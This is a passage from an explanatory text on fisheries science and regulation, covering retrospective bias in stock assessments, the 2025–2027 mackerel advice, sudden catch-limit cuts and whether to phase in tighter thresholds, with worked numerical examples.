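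But a replacement model can be wrong too. Each of the three causes has a different repair, and each repair can remove the pattern even if it doesn't address the real cause. The working group found that some repaired models passed the usual checks but were further from the truth than the originals. In *Validation of Alternative Stock Assessment Hypotheses*, a study of shortfin mako sharks, Kell warns that analysts can even remove a pattern by ignoring data. Kell instead used hindcasting, which tests how well a model predicts observations that the analyst has held back.

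Legault's *Rose vs. Rho* (2020) compares adjusting the estimate by rho with using a set of models that each remove the retrospective pattern in a different way. The rho adjustment is quick but leaves a sudden break between the last year and the years before it. The set of models takes far more time and can give very different histories of the stock. Neither method identifies the cause of the pattern. Legault prefers the set of models where time and expertise allow.

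Correcting for a retrospective pattern can be useful even when nobody knows its cause. Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022), in *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, simulated 50 years of managing Gulf of Maine cod, with an assessment every three years. They tried three explanations for the cod's retrospective pattern: unreported catches, higher natural mortality, or some of both. Where natural mortality had risen, the stock tended to crash if managers used the uncorrected estimates. Correcting by rho prevented the crashes, although overfishing still occurred more often than not. For New England pollock, whose stock stayed healthy either way, the correction mostly reduced the catch in the first decade, so it was worthwhile only for cod.

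A negative rho is harder to deal with, because correcting for it raises the estimate. For southern hake, rho for the spawning stock went from −0.28 in 2017 to −0.56 in 2020, according to *Southern Hake Retrospective Analysis* (2020). Correcting the latest estimate by dividing it by 1 − 0.56 would have multiplied it by about 2.3. Few managers would want to raise catches that much because of an error they could not explain.

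The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission wrote its *Retrospective Pattern Advice Document* (2024) because American and ICES guidelines had given opposite advice on whether to correct the same assessments. The commission recommends a correction if rho is beyond the warning value and the corrected estimate also falls outside the original estimate's 90% confidence interval. In less clear cases, analysts consider other evidence. In one worked example, a short-lived species has a rho of 0.22, below the warning value of 0.30. The commission still recommends a correction, partly because the previous assessment had also ended with two apparently excellent years for young fish, estimates that were lowered once later data came in.

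The commission's procedure also corrects overestimates of the stock more readily than underestimates. That is prudent if overfishing is the worse error, but it builds caution into the estimate, where fishing communities may not notice it. If the safety margin already includes the same caution, the catch limit will be stricter than intended. It would be clearer to correct both kinds of error equally readily and put all the caution in the margin.

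### Checks before acting on a surprising result

A surprising result deserves some checks before anyone changes a threshold. The easiest check is to leave out one data point at a time and see whether the result holds. *What caused the increase in retrospective pattern* explains that in the 2025 provisional assessment of chub mackerel in the Northwest Pacific, estimates of recent stock size fell mainly because every survey index for 2023 was lower than the model had predicted. One low year can reflect a real decline, and this is more likely when several indices agree, but they could also agree because the fish had moved. The opposite error is also possible. In northern cod, an unusually high survey in 1986 made the stock look healthier than it was.

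Two sources may also share the same evidence. If two independent studies both give 60 ± 20, the estimate of 100 ± 20 should fall to 73 ± 12, and the threshold to 59. If the second study only reanalyses the first one's data, the estimate should stay at 80 ± 14, its value after the first study, and the threshold at 62. If the studies partly overlap and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate should fall to 77 ± 13. Analysts should therefore trace each study to its original data before counting it separately.

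A change in how people measure something can look like a change in the thing itself. If a new net catches 40% fewer fish than the old one, a survey index will fall from 100 to 60 with no change in the stock. For Northeast Arctic cod, Breivik and colleagues report that the survey area had grown some years before scientists noticed a retrospective pattern. Once the model allowed the survey to catch a different share of the stock before and after the change, the pattern disappeared. This explanation is convincing because the survey is known to have changed. A break that an analyst adds to the model only to remove the pattern deserves much less trust. Where possible, scientists should use the old and new methods side by side for a while to measure the difference directly.

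Finally, a result may have reached the regulator because it was alarming or welcome. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it can make a threshold too strict or too loose. If ten laboratories measure the same safe level and only the lowest result makes the news, a regulator who treats it as an ordinary measurement will probably tighten the threshold for no reason. The remedy is to find out how many measurements were made and use them all.

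Selection can also happen inside one laboratory. Suppose the true safe level is 100 and the laboratory's measurements of it have a standard deviation of 20. Staff repeat a measurement only when the result is below 100, which would mean an unwelcome tightening of the threshold, and then average the two results. Their final figures will average 104, even though they made every measurement honestly. An agency should therefore apply the same checks to welcome and unwelcome results.

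### When the model itself may be wrong

The weighted average always reduces uncertainty, however badly the old estimate and the new measurement disagree. That makes sense if the old estimate is 100 ± 20 and the measurement is 60 ± 20. The gap of 40 is 1.4 times its standard deviation of 28, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If the measurement were 20 ± 20, chance would produce so large a gap only about once in 200 times, yet the formula would give 60 ± 14, a confident estimate of a value that neither source makes likely. It would then be more sensible to suspect that the measurement is faulty or that the model behind the old estimate is wrong.

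Evidence against a model should usually widen the posterior as well as shift it. Suppose a stock assessment gives 100 ± 20. Scientists then find signs that natural mortality is higher than they assumed, and a second model with the higher rate gives 60 ± 20 from the same data. At most one of the two models is right, so averaging their results as if they were independent measurements would hide the disagreement.

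If scientists think each model equally likely to be right, the posterior is a single broad hump, almost flat between 60 and 100. Its mean is still 80, but its standard deviation is 28 instead of 14, and its 10% quantile is about 43 instead of 62. The regulator should tighten the threshold from 74 to 43, much further than a new measurement of 60 ± 20 would justify. Later research on natural mortality could move the threshold back to 74 if the first model proved right, or down to 34 if the second did.

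## Why reassessments produce sudden large cuts

Catch limits sometimes fall by 70% from one year to the next, though a fish stock seldom loses that much of its weight in a year. A real decline often explains only part of the cut. Scientists may also have corrected several years of error at once or become less sure of their estimate, and some decision rules turn a small change in an estimate into a very large change in a threshold.

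### Errors that build up over time

If a fish stock shrinks by 10% a year, its catch limit has to fall by 10% a year too. If scientists reassess the stock only every five years, the limit stays the same until the reassessment and then has to fall by 41% at once. The cut will probably be larger still, because a fleet that keeps catching the same amount takes a growing share of the remaining fish. The gap between the limit and the stock grows more slowly when the stock has no trend. If the stock is as likely to rise by 10% in a year as to fall by 10%, the typical gap after five years is about 22% (10% × √5).

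Something like this happened to Gulf of Maine cod, off the north-eastern United States. An assessment in 2008 put the spawning stock at about 34,000 tonnes in 2007 and treated the fish born in 2005 as an unusually large generation. The next assessment, in 2011, put the 2010 spawning stock at about 12,000 tonnes, a fifth of its target. The 2005 generation was much smaller than first estimated, and managers had relied on it to set catch limits for three years. They set a temporary limit of 6,700 tonnes for 2012, then cut it by 77% to 1,550 tonnes for 2013.

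A model can also be wrong in the same direction every year, a pattern measured with Mohn's rho. If scientists know about the bias but leave it uncorrected, a new model may remove it all at once. If the old model overestimates the stock by 25%, removing the bias lowers the estimate by 20%. Many decision rules also reduce the permitted fishing rate in proportion to the estimated stock once it is below a certain size. If both the old and new estimates are below that size, the rate also falls by 20%, and the catch limit falls by 36%.

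A new model can loosen a threshold just as abruptly. *PelAC Fishing Opportunities 2026* (2025) reports that the old model for western horse mackerel put the stock below its danger level and the advised catch was zero, while the model adopted in 2024 put the stock near the much higher level at which normal fishing can resume. The Pelagic Advisory Council (2026) noted that the ICES report on that change described ICES's process as reacting to deteriorating assessments instead of anticipating them, and urged ICES to follow through on its long-term research plan.

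Officials can cause a sudden cut even when the science is up to date. Changing a threshold requires consultation and provokes complaints, so they may wait until the case for change is overwhelming. If a fish stock shrinks by 7% a year and officials act only when the limit needs to fall by a quarter, they will make one 25% cut in the fourth year instead of four cuts of 7%. The managers of northern cod in Canada also put off part of a needed cut by spreading it over several years. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a committee is holding back bad news or waiting for better data unless it publishes its estimate every year, even when the threshold stays the same.

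Governments did not act on public warnings about Northeast Atlantic mackerel. ICES lowered its catch advice by 8% for 2021 and then by 7%, 2%, 5% and 22% over the next four years, according to yearly figures from the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute. Catches still stayed above a million tonnes a year until 2023. *Sparks fly over ICES mackerel advice* (Quentin, 2025) reports that NAPA, a coalition of retailers and seafood suppliers, counted more than a million tonnes of catch above the advice in five years. The stock would probably have needed a smaller cut for 2026 if governments had followed the earlier ones.

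### Assumptions that rescale the whole estimate

Scientists estimate past fish numbers partly by working backwards from the survivors. Ignoring deaths from fishing, if 1,000 fish of one generation are alive at age eight and 14% die of natural causes each year, there must have been about 2,500 at age two. If 22% die each year, there must have been about 4,400. Raising the assumed natural mortality therefore raises the estimate of the past stock, even when the number of survivors is unchanged.

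The danger level usually comes from the same reconstruction. For mackerel, it is one of the past stock sizes, so it rises when scientists revise those upward. The sustainable fishing rate tends to fall, because the same catches are now a smaller share of a larger stock. These changes rarely cancel exactly, so the catch limit usually changes, but a higher stock estimate alone is not enough to tell whether it will rise or fall.

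### Uncertainty that widens the margin

New evidence can tighten a threshold without lowering the best estimate. If scientists find that σ is 0.5 rather than the assumed 0.3, the quantile rule with a 10% accepted chance of error lowers the limit by more than a fifth.

Old data can have the same effect. In April 2026, scientific advisers recommended that Icelandic whalers take no more than 168 minke whales that year. The estimate of whale numbers did not change, but the advisers then lowered the figure to 134 because they had forgotten the 20% precautionary reduction that the International Whaling Commission's rules require when there are no new counts, according to Vísir's *Lækka ráðgjöf um hrefnuveiðar vegna villu í útreikningi*.

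More often the estimate and the margin change together. In autumn 2026, the advised catch of Icelandic capelin, a small fish, fell by 70%, from 358,000 to 105,800 tonnes. Fishnews reported that the first figure came from a survey of young fish, and that a later survey of the fishable stock implied a catch of only 158,700 tonnes. The decision rule allows two-thirds of that amount until scientists have done further surveys in winter. The new survey therefore lowered the figure by 56%, and the provisional margin cut the remainder by a third. Storms and ice kept the survey ships from fully covering the northern part of the capelin's range, so the scientists accepted that the true stock could be larger.

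### Decision rules with a step

Suppose that the safe level of some activity is either 100 or 30, and that the decision rule allows at most a 10% chance of setting the threshold above the safe level. If scientists give the lower value a probability of 8%, the regulator can set the threshold at 100. If that probability rises to 12%, the regulator has to cut the threshold to 30, because any higher threshold now has at least a 12% chance of being too high.

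Weak evidence can cause this 70% cut. A test result will raise the probability that the safe level is 30 from 8% to 12% if that result is about 1.6 times as likely when the safe level is 30 as when it is 100. The same result lowers the average estimate by only 3%.

| | Probability of 30 is 8% | Probability of 30 is 12% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 94.4 | 91.6 | −3% |
| Threshold under the 10% rule | 100 | 30 | −70% |
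| The same rule, if the two values are 100 ± 10 and 30 ± 3 | 80 | 33 | −59% |
| Threshold that minimises squared error, with excess nine times as bad | 69 | 61 | −11% |

The third row gives each possible value some spread, which makes the example more realistic, but most of the drop remains. The last row uses a different rule, under which the loss from an error grows with the square of the error's size, so being wrong by 20 is four times as bad as being wrong by 10. The best threshold is then a compromise between 30 and 100 that moves gradually with the probability. However, the regulator is stricter from the start, setting the threshold at 69 when the 10% rule would still allow 100.

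The 10% rule doesn't account for how far the threshold might exceed the safe level. Once the probability that the safe level is 30 passes 10%, the rule treats thresholds of 31 and 100 as equally unacceptable, even though 100 would do far more harm if the safe level were 30. A regulator who wants to avoid sudden cuts can therefore look for a different rule as well as better evidence.

### Mackerel from 2024 to 2026

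In September 2024, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. This was 22% less than the previous year's advice, mainly because the stock had declined and scientists had lowered their estimate of its size (ICES, 2024). The following March, ICES reviewed the assessment model. The model fitted the egg survey badly, and successive assessments had changed the estimates of past stock size by up to two million tonnes (Pelagic Advisory Council, 2025). The old model used a fixed rate of natural mortality, while the new one assumed that the rate varied with age. The new model also changed the reference points, the levels that ICES compares the stock with.

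| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level, Blim (tonnes) | 2,000,000 | 3,067,017 | +53% |
| Trigger level (tonnes) | 2,580,000 | 4,119,337 | +60% |
| Target fishing rate, FMSY | 0.26 | 0.191 | −27% |

FMSY is the fishing rate that should give the largest catch in the long run. When the spawning stock is below the trigger level, ICES lowers the rate in proportion:

advised rate = FMSY × spawning stock / trigger level

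The new model put the 2025 spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes. That was above the old trigger level, so by that standard ICES had no reason to lower the fishing rate, but it was 11% below the new danger level. An estimate should be compared only with reference points from the same model. Comparing the new estimate with the old level is an easy mistake, and it helps explain why people who heard that there were more mackerel than scientists had thought did not expect a cut.

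The formula gave a rate of 0.127 and a catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. But because the stock was below the danger level, ICES also required at least a 50% chance that it would be above that level in 2027. With a catch of 299,010 tonnes, the stock was forecast to be 3% below the level that year. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), the most that fleets could catch and still meet this condition was 174,357 tonnes.

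A 3% shortfall in the stock thus led to a 42% cut in the catch. One year's fishing has little effect on the size of the stock a year later, so it takes a large cut to change the forecast slightly. Even with no fishing, the forecast for 2027 was only 5% above the danger level. If the whole forecast had been 5% lower, no catch would have met the condition, and if it had been 3.5% higher, the full 299,010 tonnes would have met it. Both differences are much smaller than the standard error of the estimated stock size, which is about 18%.

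The forecast also relied heavily on an assumed number of young fish, because two- and three-year-olds would make up more than 40% of the 2027 spawning stock. ICES's expert group on mackerel recommended basing this number on the years since 2014, when the number of young fish had dropped. The group that drafted the advice used only the years from 2017, when numbers were even lower. ICES guidelines call for the most plausible low-productivity scenario when a stock is below its danger level, but the Pelagic Advisory Council points out that the expert group had found no scientific justification for the later starting year.

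The council says that this choice alone reduced the advice from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes. That fits ICES's figures if the more optimistic assumption raised the forecast by the missing 3% and the recovery condition therefore no longer required a further cut. The council accepted the final number but objected that a drafting group had overruled the experts and that ICES had not published the guidelines beforehand.

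Fishing organisations were much angrier. Quentin quotes Ian Gatt of the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association, who called the starting year "arbitrary" and the assumptions "absurdly cautious". Simon Collins of the Shetland Fishermen's Association dismissed the work as "reckless guesswork". The Norwegian vessel owners' federation Fiskebåt said that fifteen years of upward and downward revisions gave the impression of a science in the dark. The complaint about the starting year is partly fair, because that choice accounts for the entire difference between 299,010 tonnes and 174,357. But the advice would have fallen by 48% even with the industry's preferred assumption.

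Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic member of parliament and biologist, argued instead that if the stock had been much larger than scientists believed, fleets had not overfished it and could have caught up to 1.4 million tonnes more at its peak. He also argued that scientists had exaggerated the effect of fishing, because the stock had declined despite being fished so lightly (Quentin, 2026, *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished*).

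Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug of Norway's Institute of Marine Research replied that a larger past stock does not mean that fleets could have caught more, because the sustainable fishing rate falls when the stock estimate rises. The table above supports the direction of this change but does not show that the two effects cancelled exactly. They blamed the decline mainly on a drop in the number of young fish, and also on catches above the advised level. *Mackerel indicators point downwards* (Quentin, 2026) adds their explanation that the old model had tended to underestimate the stock, so scientists had to revise their estimates upward as new data came in. Both sides think that something besides fishing drove much of the decline, but this is a poor argument for a higher catch, because a stock that produces fewer young fish can support less fishing.

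### Why the advice doubled for 2027

A year later ICES put the 2026 spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger level, and advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The recovery condition that had reduced the previous year's advice no longer required an extra cut. With the 2025 reference points, the ordinary formula gives a fishing rate of about 0.148, 17% higher than the year before. The new advice is 18% above the 299,010 tonnes that the same formula had given for 2026. Most of the doubling in advised catch therefore came from the end of the extra cut, and only a small part from the larger stock.

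*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's Havforskningsinstituttet, gives two reasons why the stock was above the danger level. Countries had roughly halved their catch, and a fair number of two-year-old fish had joined the spawning stock. The young fish probably mattered more. In 2025, ICES had forecast a 2026 spawning stock of only 2.78 million tonnes even with no fishing, so smaller catches alone could not have produced 3.2 million. The *IESSNS survey report 2026 PRELIMINARY* (2026) also found that the index of two-year-olds had risen above its average since 2018. Scientists may have revised their estimate of the older fish as well.

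Gatt told Strong that the improvement vindicated the governments that had set a catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, but it is weak evidence for that. ICES had calculated that the stock would have a 43% chance of being above the danger level in 2027 with that catch, so a good result would not have been surprising even if the risk was too high. The new data are stronger evidence for Gatt's earlier complaint that the assumption about young fish was too cautious, though one good year does not settle the question. The Norwegian institute still estimates a 33% risk that the stock will fall below the danger level in 2028, even if fleets keep to the advice.

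In June 2026, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands had already asked ICES to simulate alternatives to the rule that would always allow some fishing, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules* (2026). They proposed testing minimum fishing rates from 0 to 0.1 and asked how long the stock would take to recover under each. They also asked ICES to flag any point at which the advice would change abruptly.

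A minimum fishing rate of 0.1 would have allowed a catch of about 238,000 tonnes in 2026 instead of 174,357. It would reduce the sudden drop at the danger level but not remove it. With the current reference points, the ordinary formula gives a rate of 0.142 for a stock at that level. Switching to the minimum rate there would cut the advised rate by 30%, compared with 100% under a rule that stopped all fishing. The drawback is that fishing would continue even when the stock was too small to recover quickly.

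The governments' other proposal would replace the step with a steep slope, lowering the rate in a straight line from the trigger level to zero at the danger level, again with a minimum. The fishing rate for a stock 10% below the trigger level would be 39% lower, compared with 10% lower under the ordinary formula. Managers would have to start cutting much earlier, while the stock was still well above the danger level.

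### The 91% cut for Faroe Plateau cod

In November 2026, ICES recommended a catch of 552 tonnes of cod on the Faroe Plateau for 2027, down 91% from 6,075 tonnes. Boats were on course to land nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2026, so following the advice would cut the actual catch by about 95%. Local.fo (2026) reports that heavy fishing and a shortage of young fish had depleted the stock, which scientists expected to fall below its limit the following year.

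The advised catch would give the stock a 50% chance of being above the limit in 2028, and a complete fishing ban would raise this only to 55%. The 50% figure suggests ICES applied the same kind of recovery condition as for mackerel. If so, most of the cut may be due to how little cutting one year's fishing can do to rebuild the stock, and a slightly better forecast could have allowed a much larger catch.

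Critics in the Faroes pointed out that boats were catching plenty of cod. That is weak evidence of a healthy stock, because skippers go where the fish are and can keep up their catches while the stock shrinks. The critics also suspect that cod sometimes move into deeper water, outside the area that surveys cover. Fishermen have found unusually large pebbles in cod stomachs, which they take as a sign that the fish have been feeding deeper. Scientists could test this by surveying the deeper water or tagging fish. They could also check whether later surveys find more old fish than earlier counts of the same generation would allow.

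The same critics say that governments sometimes ignored drastic advice and the stock recovered anyway within a year or two. A few recoveries do not show that the advice was wrong, since even a stock with a low chance of recovery will sometimes recover. A full comparison of past forecasts with later estimates would be more useful. Researchers from outside ICES and the Faroese institute could do it, which would also answer the complaint that the two bodies have a monopoly on advice.

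### How to split a large revision into its causes

ICES attributed the 70% cut in its mackerel advice to the decline in the stock, the recovery condition and the new model. It did not say how much each contributed. An agency can work this out by changing one factor at a time and recording the threshold after each change.

1. Measure the real change. Take the new assessment and compare its estimate for the current year with its estimate for the year behind the old threshold. Both estimates come from the same data and model, so the difference between them is the best available measure of what happened to the stock.
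2. Measure the effect of new data. Refit the old model with the new data and see how far its estimate for that earlier year has moved.
3. Measure the effect of the new model. Fit both models to the same data and compare their estimates for the earlier year, each as a fraction of its own danger level. Comparing tonnes would be misleading, as it was for mackerel.
4. Measure the effect of the margin. Keep the best estimate fixed, and change only the uncertainty and the accepted risk.
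5. Measure the effect of the rule. Apply any new formula. If the formula is the same as before, check whether the estimate has crossed a point where the advice changes in a step.

Here is an invented example, for a catch limit of 1,000 tonnes. The last column gives each cause's share of the total cut.

| Cause | Effect on the limit | Limit afterwards (tonnes) | Share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
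| Real decline in the stock | −10% | 900 | 8% |
| New data | −20% | 720 | 18% |
| New model | −10% | 648 | 8% |
| Wider margin | −12.5% | 567 | 11% |
| Rule halves the fishing rate below the trigger level | −50% | 284 | 55% |

The percentages in the second column cannot simply be added, because each applies to what the previous step left. Logarithms solve this problem:

share = ln(limit after the step / limit before it) / ln(final limit / original limit)

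When the effects multiply, these shares do not depend on the order of the steps.

If the rule cuts the fishing rate sharply when the stock estimate falls below a trigger level, the agency should also repeat the calculation without each change in turn and report which changes were needed to set off the cut. Suppose the trigger in the example is 70% of the old stock estimate, and the real decline, the new data and the new model together bring the estimate down to 65%. Without the new model, the estimate would have been 72%, the rule would not have halved the fishing rate, and the limit would have been 630 tonnes instead of 284. The same would have happened without the real decline. In this case, a fishing community that could show a mistake in any one of the three would have grounds to ask for more than double the catch.

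The published catch options for mackerel partly show what caused the cut for 2026. On a log scale, the fall from 576,958 to 299,010 tonnes accounts for 55% of the cut, and the further fall to 174,357 tonnes, which came from the recovery condition, accounts for 45%. The first fall combines the effects of the real decline, the new data and the new model. To separate them, ICES would have to run the old model on the 2025 data and compare the result with the new model's, each relative to its own danger level.

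## Choosing between an immediate and a gradual change

An agency that has chosen a new threshold must also decide how quickly to introduce it. A gradual change prolongs the harm, but an immediate one makes adjustment harder. Boat owners who must sell at once get poor prices, and crew members who would have retired in a few years lose their jobs. The better choice depends on how the harm grows with delay and how the losses from adjustment grow with speed.

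### The cost of delay and the cost of change

Suppose a catch limit should fall from 100 to 60 units a year. Managers could cut it immediately or, as US fisheries rules sometimes allow, phase in the cut. Three equal yearly steps would give limits of about 87, 73 and 60. The limit would be about 27 units too high in the first year and 13 in the second, for a total excess of 40 units. An immediate cut avoids this excess, so the phase-in is worthwhile only if it saves enough in adjustment costs.

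The value of the fish the fleet no longer catches is not an adjustment cost. Managers already weighed that loss against the harm of overfishing when they arrived at 60, and counting it again will delay every cut.

Let each unit-year of excess do 1 unit of harm, and let the adjustment cost in any year be c times the square of that year's step. Doubling a step then quadruples its cost, which may be realistic if a small cut idles a few old boats and a large one bankrupts their owners. The total costs are

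immediate cut: c × 40² = 1,600c

three equal steps: 3 × c × 13.3² + 40 = 533c + 40

The two are equal when c is 0.0375, and each then costs 60. If adjustment is more expensive than that, the phase-in is better.

But the first step of a phase-in should be the largest, rather than equal to the others, because an early cut lowers the excess in every year that follows. With c at 0.0375, cutting to 73 in the first year and 60 in the second costs only 47.

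Suppose harm rises with the square of the excess, so that an excess of 20 causes four times as much harm in a year as an excess of 10. This can strengthen or weaken the case for a phase-in, depending on how large the harm is initially.

| Harm per year | Total harm during three equal steps | Adjustment cost c at which the two options break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each unit of excess | 40 | 0.0375 |
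| Square of the excess | 889 | 0.83 |
| Square of the excess, divided by 40 | 22 | 0.021 |

In the second row, one unit of excess does as much harm as in the first row, but 40 units do far more, which makes the phase-in much harder to justify. In the third row, the starting excess of 40 units does the same harm as in the first row, and the phase-in looks better than it did there because its first step removes the most harmful part of the excess.

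When harm and adjustment cost both grow with the square, the cheapest policy is partial adjustment, which closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. If a year's harm is q times the square of the excess, that share, s, satisfies

s² / (1 − s) = q / c

If q and c are equal, managers should close 62% of the remaining gap each year, giving limits of 75, 66 and 62 in the first three years. If c, the weight on adjustment, is four times q, they should close 39% each year, giving limits of 84, 75 and 69.

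Other adjustment costs give no reason for a phase-in. If each unit of the cut costs the same whenever it is made, spreading the cut out saves only some interest. A fixed cost for every change, such as the cost of a public consultation or rewriting a regulation, counts against a phase-in, because a cut made in three steps incurs it three times. A fixed cost can also justify waiting until the gap between the current threshold and the right one is large enough to be worth closing, then closing it all at once. For example, suppose the right threshold falls by 2 units a year, each change costs 100, and each unit of excess costs 1 per year. The cheapest policy is then to cut the threshold by 20 units every ten years.

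### Counting uncertainty twice

The posterior already includes the uncertainty in the new estimate, so the common argument that this uncertainty justifies a gradual change is usually mistaken.

As shown earlier, a survey result of 60 ± 40 should move an estimate of 100 ± 20 only to 92, because the survey is noisy. If the agency then goes only a third of the way to 92 for the same reason, it counts the noise twice and ends up at about 97. That estimate would be right if the survey's standard deviation were 75, nearly twice the actual 40.

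Uncertainty also tends to make a phase-in less cautious than an immediate change, because greater uncertainty calls for a wider margin and therefore a tighter threshold. Suppose the posterior for the safe level is centred at 85.6 with a standard deviation of 20, and the regulator accepts a 10% chance of setting the threshold too high. The threshold should then be 60. If the regulator instead lowers it from 100 to 60 in three equal annual steps, the chance that it is too high is 52% in the first year, about five times the accepted risk, and 27% in the second.

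Officials who do not trust the posterior should correct it, which usually means widening it and tightening the threshold further. They can reasonably wait a few weeks while staff check a surprising result, since until then they have no posterior to act on. They can also phase in a change to save jobs, but they should say that is the reason, so that people can judge whether the jobs are worth the extra risk.

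### When waiting for information pays

Delaying a change to a threshold can be worthwhile if better information is coming soon and the harm done in the meantime can be undone.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safe level has fallen. If it has, keeping the old limit does 40 units of harm a year. Tightening the limit means scrapping boats, which does 100 units of harm that can't be undone if the cut proves unnecessary. A study will show in a year whether the level has fallen. Cutting now does 100 units of harm, while waiting does 140 if the cut proves necessary and none if it doesn't, for an average of 70. Managers should therefore wait for the study, even though an immediate cut would be better than keeping the old limit for more than five years.

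In general, waiting is cheaper if

p × H × D < (1 − p) × K

where p is the probability that the cut is needed, H is the yearly harm if it is, D is the number of years until the study reports and K is the cost that nobody can recover. In the example, managers should wait if the study will take less than two and a half years. If the probability that the cut is needed were 80%, they should wait no more than seven or eight months. A study that might give the wrong answer would justify less delay still.

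The result changes if the harm is permanent. If a year of overfishing did damage worth 400 in total, waiting would lead to an average loss of 250, so managers should cut at once.

An agency that wants to wait should be able to say which study it is waiting for, when the results are due, and which results would change its decision, not just that more research is needed.

### Irreversible choices and the prospect of learning

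Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, one by Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. In the standard example, a developer who waits to build on a wilderness can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been developed.

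Suppose developing a wilderness is worth 60, and preserving it is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Development is better on today's information, since preservation is worth only 50 on average. But suppose people will learn the value of preservation next year, and a year's delay would reduce the value of development to 55. Waiting is then worth 77.5, the average of 100 if they preserve the land and 55 if they develop it. The chance to learn justifies protecting the land now, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

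This reasoning supports tightening a threshold at once when the harm is permanent. It can also support delay, because protection can involve irreversible costs too. The OECD mentions investment in fishing fleets as an example of equipment with only one use. Scrapping the boats in the previous example was also hard to reverse, and there the prospect of learning favoured delay. The choice depends on whether the harm or the cost of protection would be harder to undo. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some conclusions about option value need changing when the choice is a matter of degree, as it is for most thresholds, rather than all or nothing.

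In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general test for whether the prospect of learning more calls for more caution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies it to substances that may prove toxic. The test is based on how one more unit of activity today changes expected future welfare. Suppose the unit lowers expected welfare by 10 if people will still think a high level of harm 50% likely. With better research, they are equally likely to conclude that the probability is 10% or 90%, and the unit lowers expected welfare by 1 or 25 respectively. The average loss rises to 13, so the prospect of research means society should do less of the activity today. If the two losses were 1 and 15, the average would be 8 and society should do more.

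The test is hard to apply when harm builds up over time. Gollier and colleagues therefore built a model in which people consume a product in two periods, research results arrive between the two, and damage depends on accumulated consumption. Better research has two opposing effects. People can adapt later to what they learn, so they have less reason to hold back now. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad, which makes their future less predictable and gives them a reason to be careful today.

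The second effect is stronger only if people are sufficiently "prudent", meaning that they save more when the future becomes riskier. In the model, prudence has to be more than twice risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences with consumption x and a risk-aversion parameter γ, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes

γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1

Gollier and colleagues give a numerical example with two equally likely levels of damage. With γ at 0.5, research that shifts the odds from 50:50 to 70:30 in either direction lowers the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people also cannot remove the substance later. With γ at 1, research makes no difference unless the inability to remove the substance affects the choice. With γ at 2, research justifies consuming more today if the damage is reversible, but if it is irreversible, that is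 a reason to consume less, which works against the effect of research.

According to Gollier and colleagues, published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the theory does not give a general answer. They also cite work by Charles Kolstad in which precaution is not the best policy because society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, describe the principle as the view that expected scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. That goes too far as a rule for every case, but it is sound when the harm is permanent and most of the cost of protection can be recovered.

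### Brainard's argument for cautious steps

The best-known argument for small moves under uncertainty comes from monetary policy. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) considers a policymaker who does not know how strongly the economy will respond to a policy change. A US Federal Reserve speech (2024) summarises the result: policymakers should respond more cautiously to shocks when the power of monetary policy is uncertain. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve quoted in the speech, wrote that the result was "never far from my mind" in that job.

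Here is an environmental version. A regulator wants pollution in a river to fall by 40 units. Each unit taken off the permitted discharge will reduce pollution by either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability. The average is 1, so a regulator who ignored the uncertainty would cut the discharge by 40. But a larger cut also makes the outcome less predictable. If the loss grows with the square of the miss in either direction, the best cut is

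40 × mean effect / (mean effect² + variance of effect) = 40 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 32

This argument supports making a smaller change, but not making it gradually. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to a series of decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is then the best policy.

The argument is weak for most safety thresholds. It applies when the effect of the policy is uncertain, but with a threshold the uncertainty is usually about which level is safe. If the regulator knew that each unit of discharge added exactly one unit of pollution, but was unsure whether pollution had to fall by 20 or by 60, the formula would give the average, 40, with no reduction for caution. A catch limit is closer to this case, because cutting the limit by a tonne cuts the catch by roughly a tonne if fleets obey it.

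Brainard's result also depends on treating misses in both directions as equally bad. If each unit of shortfall from the target reduction in pollution is instead nine times as bad as each unit of overshoot, uncertainty raises the best cut in discharge from 40 units to 80, rather than lowering it to 32. A cut of 80 units is enough to reach the target even if the weaker effect is the true one.

Central bankers make an exception to gradual change when a problem could make itself worse during a delay. *Fed's Jefferson doesn't comment on monetary policy or his economic outlook* (investingLive, 2023) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said high uncertainty could justify an aggressive response if people might lose confidence that inflation would stay low. Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank took a similar view in a speech on high inflation, *Monetary policy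 and the Great Volatility* (2022). According to the trade publication FOW (2022), she preferred forceful action to caution, even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment, partly because inflation was so uncertain. A shrinking fish stock that produces fewer young each year poses a similar problem.

### Unknown tipping points

Some systems change abruptly and permanently once they pass a tipping point, and nobody knows where that point is. How quickly to revise the safety threshold for such a system depends on whether the tipping point is a level of activity or a level of something the activity gradually uses up.

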